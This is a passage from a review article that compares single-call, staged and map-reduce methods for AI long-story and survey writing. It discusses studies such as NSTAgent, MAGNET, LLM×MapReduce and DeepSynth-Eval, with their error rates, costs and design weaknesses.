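With GPT-5.6 Luna, RollSum and NSTAgent have similar error rates at the shortest length. As the texts get longer, RollSum gets worse while NSTAgent changes little, and at 100,000 words NSTAgent makes 2.2 fewer errors per 10,000 words. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent makes fewer errors at every length, and the gap is largest at 100,000 words. The pattern is the same when Wan and Chen use only the 50 prompts that they ran at every length. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Luna, because the gap at 100,000 words is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests when each type of error is counted only once.

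Quality scores barely changed with length, and NSTAgent never led RollSum by more than 0.25 points out of 10. No people rated the stories, so it is unknown whether readers would notice the difference in consistency or enjoy either version of a 100,000-word novel.

The longer comparison omits the single call largely because the experimenters capped each call at 32,768 output tokens, including thinking. At a target of 20,000 words, the shortest acceptable story is 16,000 words, or about 21,000 tokens, which leaves little room for thinking. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 allow four times as much output, but the experiment did not test whether they would produce a consistent 50,000-word story in one call.

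The comparison also leaves out a chapter writer that receives all the earlier chapters in full. A 100,000-word story is about 133,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context windows of current leading models. With one call for each of 40 chapters, the earlier chapters would add up to about 2.6 million input tokens. NSTAgent used 7.5 million input tokens for a story of this length with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because each chapter takes several calls and each call receives the state again. Supplying the full text might therefore be simpler and no more expensive, though a model could still overlook a detail in so much text.

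### What the tracked state adds, and where it fails

Wan and Chen removed parts of NSTAgent to see which ones mattered, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20,000-word stories.

| Version | Errors per 10,000 words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full NSTAgent | 8.4 | 9.14 |
| Without the narrative state | 9.4 | 9.05 |
| Without reading, searching or correcting earlier chapters | 9.8 | 8.98 |
| RollSum, for comparison | 10.9 | 8.99 |

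Removing either the state or the tools for looking back made the stories significantly less consistent. Without the state, the model looked back at earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31 and still made more errors, especially timeline errors and unfinished plot lines. Without the tools, it made more mistakes about details and dates. Access to the actual text helped at least as much as the state did. The model rarely corrected earlier passages, so most of the gain came from the information it had available while writing.

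GPT-5.6 Luna used the tools much less, averaging fewer than two searches even in 100,000-word stories, but it still gained from NSTAgent at that length. Wan and Chen take this to suggest that most of the benefit comes from the state. They did not run the ablation on GPT-5.6 Luna, which would have tested that directly.

Two examples show how a rolling summary can introduce errors. In a fantasy story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a prophecy-stone sings when the hero meets two of his future companions. Successive summaries changed the singing to humming and then recorded that the stone had never sung for him. A later chapter described the stone as singing for the first time since an earlier event. In a 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a doctor says she was born in 1961. The summary changed this to "approximately 1963", and near the end she gives a precise date in 1963. NSTAgent's versions of both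 stories kept the corresponding facts in separate entries, and later chapters stayed consistent with them.

Wan and Chen attribute such errors to repeated paraphrase, since RollSum's instructions set no word limit on the summary. But the two kinds of memory also differ in size. In the story with the doctor, RollSum's summary had grown to 4,278 words by the last few chapters, while NSTAgent's final state for one 100,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 18,500 words. The stories and models differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but NSTAgent may do better partly because it keeps more notes.

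A structured record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the first chapter. A few chapters later, the model called him Bishop Haldane and entered that name in the state, and the chapters that followed used it. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in RollSum's version. The model could have searched for the bishop's original name, but nothing in the process required it to. Wan and Chen suggest checking each new entry against the chapters, which NSTAgent does not yet do.

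### What the extra consistency costs

The comparison at 10,000 words uses the same model and target length throughout, but not the same budget. Wan and Chen measured costs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the first five prompts, at the provider's off-peak prices.

| Method and length | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, 10,000 words | 2 | 8,600 | 32,500 | $0.02 |
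| StoryWriter, 10,000 | 26 | 108,000 | 91,200 | $0.07 |
| NSTAgent, 10,000 | 68 | 711,700 | 159,100 | $0.17 |
| RollSum, 10,000 | 40 | 209,700 | 252,200 | $0.19 |
| DOME, 10,000 | 3,501 | 1,719,100 | 580,400 | $0.76 |
| NSTAgent, 100,000 | 259 | 7,499,400 | 953,200 | $1.32 |
| RollSum, 100,000 | 171 | 2,314,500 | 1,710,600 | $1.39 |

Even counting failed attempts, a user could get seven accepted single-call stories for the price of one NSTAgent story and keep the most consistent one. Wan and Chen did not try this, so part of NSTAgent's advantage over the single call may come from the extra tokens. RollSum is a fairer baseline because it cost about as much as NSTAgent, and it made more errors than NSTAgent in most of the comparisons.

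NSTAgent's cost depends heavily on caching, which lets the provider charge less for input it has already processed. About 60% of NSTAgent's input came from the cache, at a thirtieth of the normal price. Without caching, a 100,000-word story would cost $2.28 instead of $1.32.

These sums are small because the model is cheap. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same numbers of tokens would cost about $1.40 for a 10,000-word story written in a single call and $8.80 for one written with NSTAgent. A 100,000-word story would cost about $63 with NSTAgent and $78 with RollSum, which produces more output because it keeps rewriting its summary. But another model would use different numbers of tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna needed only 38,100 output tokens for a 10,000-word NSTAgent story,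 about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash used.

### Do better outlines lead to better stories?

NSTAgent and RollSum used the same outline, so comparing them doesn't show how to plan one. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, scored outlines and finished texts separately for seven methods. Three methods had no outline stage: a single call, a single call that told the model to think step by step, and a loop where the model criticises and revises its own text. The other four, including versions of DOME and StoryWriter, began with an outline stage.

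In the test, the model extracted an outline from an existing text, usually from a novel, and then wrote a new text from that outline. Song tried this with single chapters, sets of chapters and whole books. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the writing and all the judging, so the scores may be biased towards its own writing.

The single call ranked first for finished writing under one set of criteria, with 6.70 out of 10, and second under another, with 6.07. SuperWriter, which sets a word count for every paragraph, scored 6.61 and 6.50. The other three planning methods scored below the single call on both. SuperWriter's outlines scored clearly highest and the single call's scored lowest, but outline scores correlated only moderately with writing scores (0.43 to 0.58).

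Song judged finished writing on only six source texts, with three for each combination of method and length, and the scores within a method typically varied by one to two points. With so few texts, chance could easily produce the order of the methods. Song also tested some of the planning systems in incomplete form, leaving out StoryWriter's writing agent and switching off SuperWriter's refinement stage. The outline scores are inconsistent too, with one planning method, CogWriter, coming second in the paper's main table and last in its appendix. At most, the results give no sign that adding an outline reliably improves the finished text.

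### Stories written by character agents

*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGNET, a system that plans much less in advance. The user supplies characters and a first goal for the story. At each step, an agent for each character proposes an action, and a critic accepts it or sends it back. A narrator then chooses among the actions, writes the next paragraph and updates a shared record of the story's facts. When the characters reach a goal, or fail to reach it within 15 steps, another call sets a new one. Every 40 steps the goal moves to a different area of life, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family, because the plots otherwise began to repeat.

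Ho and colleagues compared MAGNET with a single model, with StoryWriter, and with StoryBox, another multi-agent system. They used each method to generate five stories of 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and five of 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). Two language models, acting as editors, noted problems and gave scores out of 100 for the whole story and for samples of sections and sentences.

| Method | Editors' notes, 20 pages | 100 pages | Overall score, 20 pages | 100 pages |
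|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 208 | 201 | 76.8 | 71.0 |
| StoryBox | 105 | 105 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| StoryWriter | 120 | 106 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| MAGNET | 84 | 86 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

MAGNET's lead was statistically significant in every comparison, but the systems differed in their models as well as their methods. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prose for MAGNET and for the single-model stories, while GPT-5.4 wrote it for StoryBox and StoryWriter. Only the comparison with the single model keeps the prose writer the same, and even there MAGNET also used Gemma 4 for the characters and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the critic.

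MAGNET's lead in the overall score came from individual sections and sentences, although Ho and colleagues had built it to keep long plots coherent. On the story as a whole, where the judges considered logic, themes and character arcs, the single model scored slightly higher, with 87.1 to MAGNET's 86.2 at 20 pages and 81.5 to 80.0 at 100 pages. With five stories each, differences this small count as ties.

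The editors' notes give a more favourable result, but the counts don't account for the length of the sections the judges examined. Ho and colleagues checked 320 of the notes without knowing which system had written the story, and agreed with 84%. This supports the notes the judges made, but can't reveal problems they missed.

In 20-page stories, the number of notes rose from 84 to 117 without the shared record, to 120 without the changes of goal, and to 109 without the critic. The shared-record result agrees with Wan and Chen's ablation, although each version again had only five stories. MAGNET is also expensive, at about $6 for a 20-page story and $30 for 100 pages. NSTAgent wrote nearly twice as many words as MAGNET's 100-page stories for $1.32, but it used a much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

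## What is lost when the sources are read in pieces?

A report has to take its facts from its sources, but in map-reduce the final call receives only notes on separate pieces of them. Zhou and colleagues describe two problems with this. The answer to a question may depend on facts from two different pieces. Two pieces may also contradict each other, and the notes may not show which one to trust.

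*ChunkRank* (2026), which presents software for splitting text, includes a small test with scattered facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 136 questions that each needed more than one fact. It scored 55.1 when it read the whole document in one call and 34.6 when it read pieces of about 256 tokens separately. The two methods tied on questions that needed a single fact. The documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, and the software kept the first non-blank answer, so it could not combine facts from different pieces. A better combining step might close some of the gap.

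### A record for each piece

In LLM×MapReduce, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, the map call produces a record with four fields for each piece: the relevant facts, the reasoning that leads from them to an answer, the answer, and a confidence score out of 5. If a piece contains nothing relevant, the call returns "NO INFORMATION" and later calls skip it.

Separate calls may score confidence differently, so that one call's 4 means the same as another's 2. Every map prompt therefore includes the same scored examples. The examples are about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that he can swim scores 5, that he will become an athlete 3.5, and that he can play chess 0.

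An invented example shows how the stages fit together. A user asks how accurate the winning model was in a 2025 forecasting contest, and three papers hold the evidence:

| Paper | Relevant facts | Reasoning | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A model called Heron won the contest | Names the winner but gives no accuracy | Heron, accuracy unknown | 3 |
| B | Heron reached 81% in the contest | Gives the result but not the winner | 81%, if Heron won | 4 |
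| C | Heron reached 85% in an earlier trial | The contest result was probably similar | About 85%, if Heron won | 2.5 |

If a collapse call is needed, it might merge the records of papers B and C into one, with 81% as the answer and a note that the 85% came from an earlier trial. The reduce call receives the merged record and paper A's record, connects the winner with the result, and answers 81%. With only the three answers, it would have had little basis for choosing 81% over 85%.

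The method can still fail. The model reads paper B without the winner's name, so it may treat Heron's accuracy as irrelevant and return "NO INFORMATION". The confidence score also measures how well a piece supports an answer, not whether the piece is right. If paper C wrongly gave 85% as the contest result, it would score as high as paper B.

Zhou and colleagues tested LLM×MapReduce on InfiniteBench, a set of tasks whose inputs average more than 100,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B scored 54.74 on its own and 65.97 with the system. About 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up a value by its key, where the score rose from 29.00 to 98.80. The summarising score, which matters more for writing a report, rose from 31.85 to 32.39.

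In an ablation with Llama3-70B, the average score on English-language tasks fell from 41.23 to 39.18 without the shared scoring examples, and to 25.93 without the structured record as well. The extra facts and reasoning in the record therefore helped far more than the calibrated scores.

In the same tests with Llama3-70B, LongAgent, which merges separate results, averaged 53.81, and Chain-of-Agents, which updates one running summary, averaged 15.97. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how Chain-of-Agents handles conflicts. But that is unlikely to explain why it found a hidden pass key only 9% of the time, compared with 99% for LongAgent, because a pass key has little to conflict with. Llama3-70B could read only 8,000 tokens at a time, so the key had to be carried through a dozen or more versions of the summary.

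### Writing a survey from full papers

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM×MapReduce-V2*, extended the method from answering questions to writing surveys of research. Their system organises its notes around a skeleton, an outline in which each heading has instructions on what to extract from the papers and how to compare them. It works in four steps:

1. The system groups the papers, drafts a skeleton for each group and merges the drafts.
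2. It reads each paper in full and writes a digest under the skeleton's headings, along with suggestions for improving the skeleton.
3. It combines these suggestions over several rounds. In each round it merges sets of three, chosen at random but with better odds for those that score well, and keeps the six best results. It then revises the skeleton three more times, each time choosing the best of three candidates.
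4. It writes new digests to fit the final skeleton, then drafts the lowest-level sections from them. Higher-level sections also receive the text of their subsections.

A digest written this way can keep a minor detail because a particular section needs it. A general summary, written before the outline exists, would probably leave it out.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 20 computer science surveys, using the papers each survey cites as sources, which averaged 179 papers and 2.1 million tokens per survey. Every method used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to write. The plain single call received all the papers, each cut by the same proportion to fit. A variant of the single call first wrote a skeleton from the abstracts. AutoSurvey, a system from 2024, also planned from abstracts, but wrote each section from the first 1,500 tokens of each of 60 relevant papers, about an eighth of the average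 paper.

| Measure | Single call | Single call with skeleton | AutoSurvey | LLM×MapReduce-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 94.4 | 99.0 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| Cited sentences that a source supports | 96.4% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 97.2% |
| Critical analysis | 37.1 | 41.0 | 68.4 | 72.0 |
| Distinct claims | 79 | 135 | 423 | 475 |
| Claims left after removing repeats | 74.6% | 73.0% | 32.0% | 52.2% |
| Supplied papers cited | 26.5% | 65.1% | 51.7% | 95.8% |

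LLM×MapReduce-V2 cited nearly all the papers, while the single call cited only about a quarter. Sentences with citations were about equally accurate in both, so the single call's main weakness was that it left papers out. Shortening the papers doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the input still included part of every paper. Writing a skeleton first raised the share of papers cited to 65%, even though the papers still had to fit into one call.

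Length probably explains much of the rest. An average LLM×MapReduce-V2 survey contains about 910 claims, compared with 106 in a single-call survey, calculated by dividing the number of distinct claims by the share left after removing repeats. The longer text has more room for citations, and almost half of its claims are repeats. The sources for five of the 20 surveys would now fit uncut within GPT-6 Astra's input limit, so a fairer test at equal length is possible.

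The ablations do not show which parts of the system improve the survey. Wang and colleagues varied the number of rounds but scored only the skeletons, which scored highest after seven rounds of combining and three of revision. The score was a model's estimate of how informative a skeleton was, the same kind of estimate the system uses to choose between skeletons.

### Later comparisons

The next version, *LLM×MapReduce-V3* (Chao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), turns these steps into tools that an agent can call in any order, and lets the user revise the outline. Five experts compared its surveys on 11 topics with those of Gemini's deep-research system and Manus, another commercial agent. On quality, LLM×MapReduce-V3 won 57% of the votes and Gemini 43%, which would fit a split of four votes to three. Gemini's outlines won the most votes. The comparison did not include surveys written in a single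 model call.

Two studies from 2026 make the case for elaborate reading steps look weaker. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran seven survey-writing systems on the same small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 100 topics from ten disciplines. AutoSurvey scored 3.45 out of 5 and LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 3.15, the reverse of their order in Wang and colleagues' test. AutoSurvey also led in computer science. But each system started from a topic instead of a fixed set of papers, so the difference may come from search as much as from reading.

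In *SurveyWeave*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran AutoSurvey with GPT-6.1 Sol on 36 topics, using the same target length for every system. AutoSurvey scored 77.8 out of 100, while a much simpler baseline that drafted the survey directly from 300 titles and abstracts scored 81.1. Without the marks for figures, the baseline led by 2.4 points. It also had the advantage of using papers that SurveyWeave had selected.

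SurveyWeave scored 87.5. Its agents read full texts, and the agent writing the survey can ask the one in charge of the papers for details that the notes left out. In an ablation, removing this kind of exchange between agents lowered the evidence score from 97.8 to 91.0. The full system costs about $28 per survey, compared with at most $7.70 for the baselines. GPT-6.1 Sol did some of the judging as well as the writing.

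### How accuracy falls as the input grows

A single call avoids losing information between the sources and the notes, but models use long inputs less reliably than short ones. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000, roughly the length of two papers. The longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder. In another test, all three models were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the input.

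Larger models can handle far more text, depending on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did quite well on the easier tasks, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. A model that can find one sentence among 50 papers may therefore fail to compare the findings of all 50.

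Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a formula for the score that a split process retains, as a share of the ideal score:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

The task term, ρ_task, is the share that an ideal combining step could achieve from perfect notes. The aggregation term, ρ_agg, is what remains when a real model combines those perfect notes. The model term, ρ_model, accounts for errors in the notes. If each term is 0.9, the process keeps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

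Good instructions can reduce these losses. For example, if the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, each map call has to return the two smallest numbers in its piece, because the two smallest in the whole list might both be in that piece. If each call returned only its second-smallest number, the reduce call could not recover the answer.

Xu and colleagues tested models of GPT-4o's generation on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the input helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising, but hurt when the model had to identify an unnamed character from clues throughout a script. They argue that splitting must do better beyond some length if a single call's losses grow more than proportionally with length and each piece adds only a limited loss. That length is probably greater for newer models, so these tests can't show where it is today.

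On shorter documents, it is unclear whether splitting the source helps or hurts. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (Shen and Guo, 2026) compares direct summaries of scientific articles with summaries from an older method that splits each article and combines the results. The articles averaged about 5,200 words in one collection and 2,900 in the other. Splitting raised an automatic score for factual consistency from 46 to 57 on the longer articles with DeepSeek-R1, but lowered it from 61 to 47 with Llama 3.1 70B.

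### Facts that a model reads but leaves out

A model can also read a fact correctly and then omit it. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for thorough reviews of recordings and of papers supplied as page images. GPT-5.4 listed about 50 facts from each source and checked which ones the review included. Over 21 tasks, reviews written in a single call covered 65% of the facts. When the same model transcribed the source in one pass and wrote the review from the transcript in another, coverage rose to 77%, and each review had about four fewer unsupported claims on average.

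The transcripts contained 99.9% of the facts, so the model had been able to read nearly everything it left out. This figure is high partly because the facts came from a similar transcript by the same model. Li and Shi also gave the single call a much larger thinking budget, but coverage stayed about the same. The model used the extra thinking to plan the review and never wrote out the source.

The gain came almost entirely from the recordings. Averaged by source type, Li and Shi's results show a gain of 22 percentage points for the 11 recording tasks and 0.3 points for the ten papers. The study therefore gives little reason to add a transcription pass when a report is based on papers.

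Working from the transcript alone also led to some new errors. The transcript of a paper on heat pipes had only "Reference 2 (Cotter)", but Claude Opus 4.7 added the year 1965 and a report number from memory. Such details may be correct, but the transcript does not support them. The same can happen in map-reduce when the writer has only a note on a famous paper.

For long papers, a review of a couple of thousand words was too short to cover everything in the transcript. Li and Shi therefore split the second pass into separate reviews, one for each part of the transcript. They either joined these reviews end to end or had the model merge them into one. The table shows the share of facts covered, with the number of unsupported claims in brackets.

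| Paper | One review | Partial reviews, joined | Partial reviews, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pipes, 104 pages | 78% (11) | 94% (16) | 58% (4) |
| Perovskite solar cells, 80 pages | 74% (3) | 82% (13) | 10% (1) |
| Megagauss physics, 75 pages | 68% (32) | 74% (36) | 12% (0) |
| Fairness in AI, 53 pages | 40% (15) | 52% (37) | 32% (5) |

Joining the partial reviews restored omitted facts in all four papers but added unsupported claims. Some of the gains disappeared in repeated runs. Over five runs on the perovskite paper, coverage averaged 84% for the single review and 83% for the joined reviews, while unsupported claims rose from about 5 to 17. Coverage of the fairness paper still rose, from 36% to 50%, but unsupported claims doubled from about 16 to 32. For megagauss physics, the joined reviews averaged 66% coverage, slightly below the original single review.

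### Compressing the notes a second time

Merging the partial reviews compresses the text again, as a collapse step does, so losses could build up. Suppose each round keeps 80% of the important details, selected at random. If 100 papers contain 20 important details each, 1,600 of the 2,000 remain after one round and 1,280 after two. A conclusion that depends on one detail from each of two papers needs both, and the chance that both remain is 64% after one round and 41% after two.

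| Assumed share kept per round | One detail, one round | One detail, two rounds | Both of two details, one round | Both of two details, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 64% | 41% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Real losses are less random, because a paper's headline result is likely to survive both rounds, while a caveat in a footnote may be lost in the first. The share kept can also differ from one round to the next. In Li and Shi's table, the merged reviews covered about 62% as many facts as the joined ones for the heat-pipe and fairness papers, but only 12% as many for the perovskite paper.

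Merging does not always lose this much. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the heat-pipe paper in parts, coverage was 94% with the parts joined and 98% with them merged. The two versions were almost the same length (2,777 words joined and 2,769 merged), so Claude had combined the parts without condensing them.

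## Given the same sources, is one call or a staged process more accurate?

In *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test to draw on the same papers for both methods, staged writing got more facts right than a single call and made fewer mistakes. The test covered four models and 96 survey-writing tasks. It does not show that staging caused the improvement, because the staged process also let the model read some papers in full, while the single call received only summaries.

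### Checking a survey against 200 facts

Each task starts from a published survey, usually in computer science. A language model turns the survey's title and abstract into a request for a similar survey, and the papers in its bibliography become the sources. Neither method has to search, so a better score can't be due to luck in finding papers. In many tasks, the sources total more than a million words.

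A model also draws up a checklist from the original survey. The checklists average 200 items, of which about 128 concern content, such as the method behind a particular system, and 72 concern structure. Since a survey can have many good structures, the request specifies parts of one. It might ask for methods sorted into three named categories, or for a table of datasets with the size and origin of each. Six computer science experts checked the tasks in two rounds and kept 96 out of 322.

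A judge model scores each item +1 if the generated survey states it correctly, 0 if it leaves it out and −1 if it gets it wrong. One item in Zhang and colleagues' example is that the developers of Open-RS, a small reasoning model, used reinforcement learning. The generated survey says they used distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, so it would lose a point.

Related items form groups, and each group has a threshold θ for full marks:

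group score = max(0, min(1, (correct − wrong) / θ))

precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

Suppose a group has 15 items and a threshold of 10. A survey that gets eight right and two wrong scores (8 − 2) / 10, or 60%, with a precision of 80%. A more cautious survey with six right and none wrong also scores 60%, but its precision is 100%. The content and structure scores are averages over their respective groups, and the overall score is the average over both kinds.

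The original surveys scored 96.1 with a precision of 99.6%, so the judge recognises correct statements, but this doesn't show how often it would catch wrong ones. The originals also had an advantage because the checklists came from them. Another good survey of the same papers would leave out many of the items, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 70% of a survey is wrong.

Precision has limits too. It covers only the facts on the checklist, so an invented claim about something else doesn't lower the score. It also doesn't measure whether citations are right, so a correct fact cited to the wrong paper still counts as correct.

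### The two processes

In both methods, DeepSeek-V3.2 first summarises each paper separately with the request in mind, and the software numbers the summaries so that the writer can cite them. In the single-call method, one call then receives the request, the structural instructions and all the summaries, and returns the whole survey. This is a form of map-reduce, since only the writing happens in a single call.

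The staged process uses the same summaries but has four more steps:

1. The model plans the survey from the summaries, deciding on the sections, the comparisons to make and the content of each section.
2. For each section, it selects the most important papers, reads them in full and takes notes on the section's topic.
3. It writes the section from the plan, the notes and all the sections written so far, then goes on to the next.
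4. An editing pass receives the joined sections, makes the terminology and format consistent, and returns the finished survey.

*FS-Researcher* (2026) describes another system that writes one section at a time, but gives a different reason: reports written in one go tend to read like lists of facts.

### Results for four models

| Model | Process | Overall | Content | Structure | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
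| Qwen3-30B | Single call | 6.3 | 4.8 | 11.4 | 69.5% |
| | Staged | 17.3 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Single call | 24.8 | 24.7 | 23.3 | 79.9% |
| | Staged | 35.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Single call | 23.4 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 79.8% |
| | Staged | 30.4 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Single call | 28.3 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 85.5% |
| | Staged | 33.3 | 34.8 | 26.2 | 95.3% |

The staged process raised the content score and precision of all four models. The share of mentioned items that were wrong fell from 14.5% to 4.7% with GPT-5.2, and by more than half with each of the other three models. The choice of process mattered about as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-235B with the staged process scored higher overall than GPT-5.2 with either process.

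For Qwen3-235B, Zhang and colleagues also give the share of items that were right, wrong or missing. On a checklist of 200 items, the shares come to:

| Process | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 47 | 12 | 141 |
| Staged | 60 | 5 | 135 |

The staged surveys mentioned 65 items, only six more than the single-call surveys. If they had been no more precise than those, they would have had about 52 items right and 13 wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting a larger share of items right, and only a little from mentioning more of them.

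Zhang and colleagues conclude that staged workflows "significantly outperform single-turn generation", reduce hallucinations and improve adherence to complex structural instructions. The first two claims fit the table, but the third holds only for the two Qwen models. DeepSeek-V3.2's structure score did not change, and GPT-5.2's fell by almost ten points.

The overall score partly hides this drop because, judging by GPT-5.2's figures, structure makes up only about a fifth of the score. If content and structure counted equally, GPT-5.2 would score 31.3 with a single call and 30.5 with the staged process. A user who needs a particular table or classification might therefore have done better with the single call.

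I can only guess at the cause. In a single call, the model receives every summary and every structural instruction together, which should help it fill in a table that covers the whole field. In the staged process, the plan has to assign that table to a section, and the notes for that section cover only the papers the model selected.

OpenAI's deep-research product scored 41.8 for structure and 25.1 for content, a pattern similar to that of GPT-5.2's single call. Doubao's scored 38.9 and 23.3. But Zhang and colleagues tested these products on only 39 tasks, and the products had to find the papers themselves from a list of permitted addresses. Their reports often cited only some of those papers, so the low content scores may reflect incomplete reading.

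### The staged process also read more

The main comparison simultaneously changed how the model wrote and what it read. The table shows GPT-5.2's overall scores for the combinations that Zhang and colleagues ran.

| Input | Single call | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 28.3 | Not tested |
| Summaries and notes from full papers | Not tested | 33.3 |

The experimenters could have helped to separate the two effects by giving all the notes from the staged process to a single call, or by making the section writers work from summaries alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in accuracy to selecting papers for each section, but they did not test this separately.

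The single call in *DeepSynth-Eval* may have made most of its extra mistakes because it had only summaries, rather than because it wrote in one step. In an earlier test of survey writing by Wang and colleagues, the single call received part of every paper's text, and its citations were almost as accurate as the staged system's. The two tests are only loosely comparable because they used different measures and models.

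The two processes also had different budgets, and text length was not fixed. Low-scoring models tended to write short, general overviews in a single call, so length could explain some of the gain in content, especially for Qwen3-30B, which left out 91% of the items. Length explains less of the gain in precision.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a single call with the full papers because most models they considered had context windows under 256,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra could take in about 690,000 words of papers, which is probably enough for some of the 96 tasks but too little for the many with over a million words.

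### When the editor returned a placeholder

A fault in the last step also lowered GPT-5.2's staged scores. The editing pass was supposed to return the whole survey, but GPT-5.2 often replaced sections with notes referring to the draft. In one survey on retrieval, it returned the full introduction, then five headings with notes such as "[Content unchanged from draft Section II.]", then another full section. The judge received this version, so it could not give credit for anything in the missing sections.

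Leaving out the faulty surveys raises GPT-5.2's overall score from 33.3 to 37.0, its content score to 39.0 and its structure score to 28.4. Precision stays about the same, at 95.0%. But only 59 of the 96 tasks remain, and these may be easier, for example because the model is more likely to return a short draft in full. The single call's 28.3 is an average over all 96 tasks, so comparing it with 37.0 does not fairly measure the gain. Zhang and colleagues do not give the single call's score on the same 59 tasks, which a fair comparison would need.

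The fault does not explain why GPT-5.2 followed structural instructions less well. Even without the faulty surveys, its structure score was almost eight points below the single call's average.

Software could catch this kind of failure by comparing each edited section with its draft, and keeping the draft if the edit has cut a thousand words to one line. Then all 96 surveys would have counted, and the benefit of staging would have been easier to measure.

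### Three smaller comparisons

Three other studies are often relevant to the same question, but they are much smaller, and two of them concern short texts. Tian, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Template-Based Financial Report Generation in Agentic and Decomposed Information Retrieval*, generated financial and climate reports from templates. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, tested answers to research questions. Nihlstrand and Lundberg (2025), in *Automatic Engineering Report Generation Using Multi-Agent Systems and Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, had engineers at Volvo rate reports on truck tests.

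| Texts | Sample | Length | Long documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys in *DeepSynth-Eval* | 96 tasks | Full surveys with several sections | Yes |
| Template reports | 74 financial documents from five companies; 7 climate reports | 25 or 78 sentences on average for the financial reports | No |
| Research answers | 13 questions about 24 papers | 385 or 604 words on average | No |
| Truck-test reports | One report per method | Full reports; one prompt suggested more than 2,000 words | Probably |

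### Splitting a request into smaller questions

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of filling in a report template. In AgenticIR, six agents receive the full template and decide how to divide the work. In DecomposedIR, a fixed process turns each section into smaller questions, such as how a chipmaker's revenue compares with the previous quarter's. It answers each question from three retrieved passages and the company's financial statements, then combines the answers by section. Both methods are staged and differ in whether the agents or the developer divides the work, so the comparison doesn't show whether a staged process is more accurate than one call.

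GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the reports. The table gives the average of its scores, from 1 to 5, for four qualities of the financial reports. In the versions with revision, the model could check its text against those same qualities and adjust it.

| Version | Sentences | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticIR | 25 | 3.1 |
| AgenticIR with revision | 32 | 3.4 |
| DecomposedIR | 78 | 3.7 |
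| DecomposedIR with revision | 96 | 3.9 |

The scores rise in the same order as the lengths. DecomposedIR may well have found more of what an analyst wants, but a judge that prefers longer texts would also have produced this ranking. The score for correct reasoning about the company's results, the quality closest to accuracy, rose from 3.6 to 4.0 without revision. Tian and colleagues write that DecomposedIR won on every measure, but AgenticIR scored slightly higher for key financial facts (0.26 to 0.23) on a second measure, which judges each sentence.

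Tian and colleagues had expert summaries to compare with the seven climate reports. DecomposedIR's reports shared more words with these summaries than AgenticIR's did, scoring 0.32 to 0.24. This suggests more similar content, but two texts can share most of their words and still give different figures.

Cochran did check claims against sources, and found that splitting a question made the citations worse. In the basic method, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the 24 papers once and gives the model the five most relevant passages. In the split method, the model first breaks the question into two to five smaller ones. The system searches the papers separately for each smaller question and answers it, then gives the passages cited in those answers to a final call that writes the whole answer. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers in both methods.

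| Measure | One search | Split question |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 385 | 604 |
| Connecting findings across papers, out of 10 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Claims with a citation | 132 | 219 |
| Supported by the cited passage | 53.8% | 32.4% |
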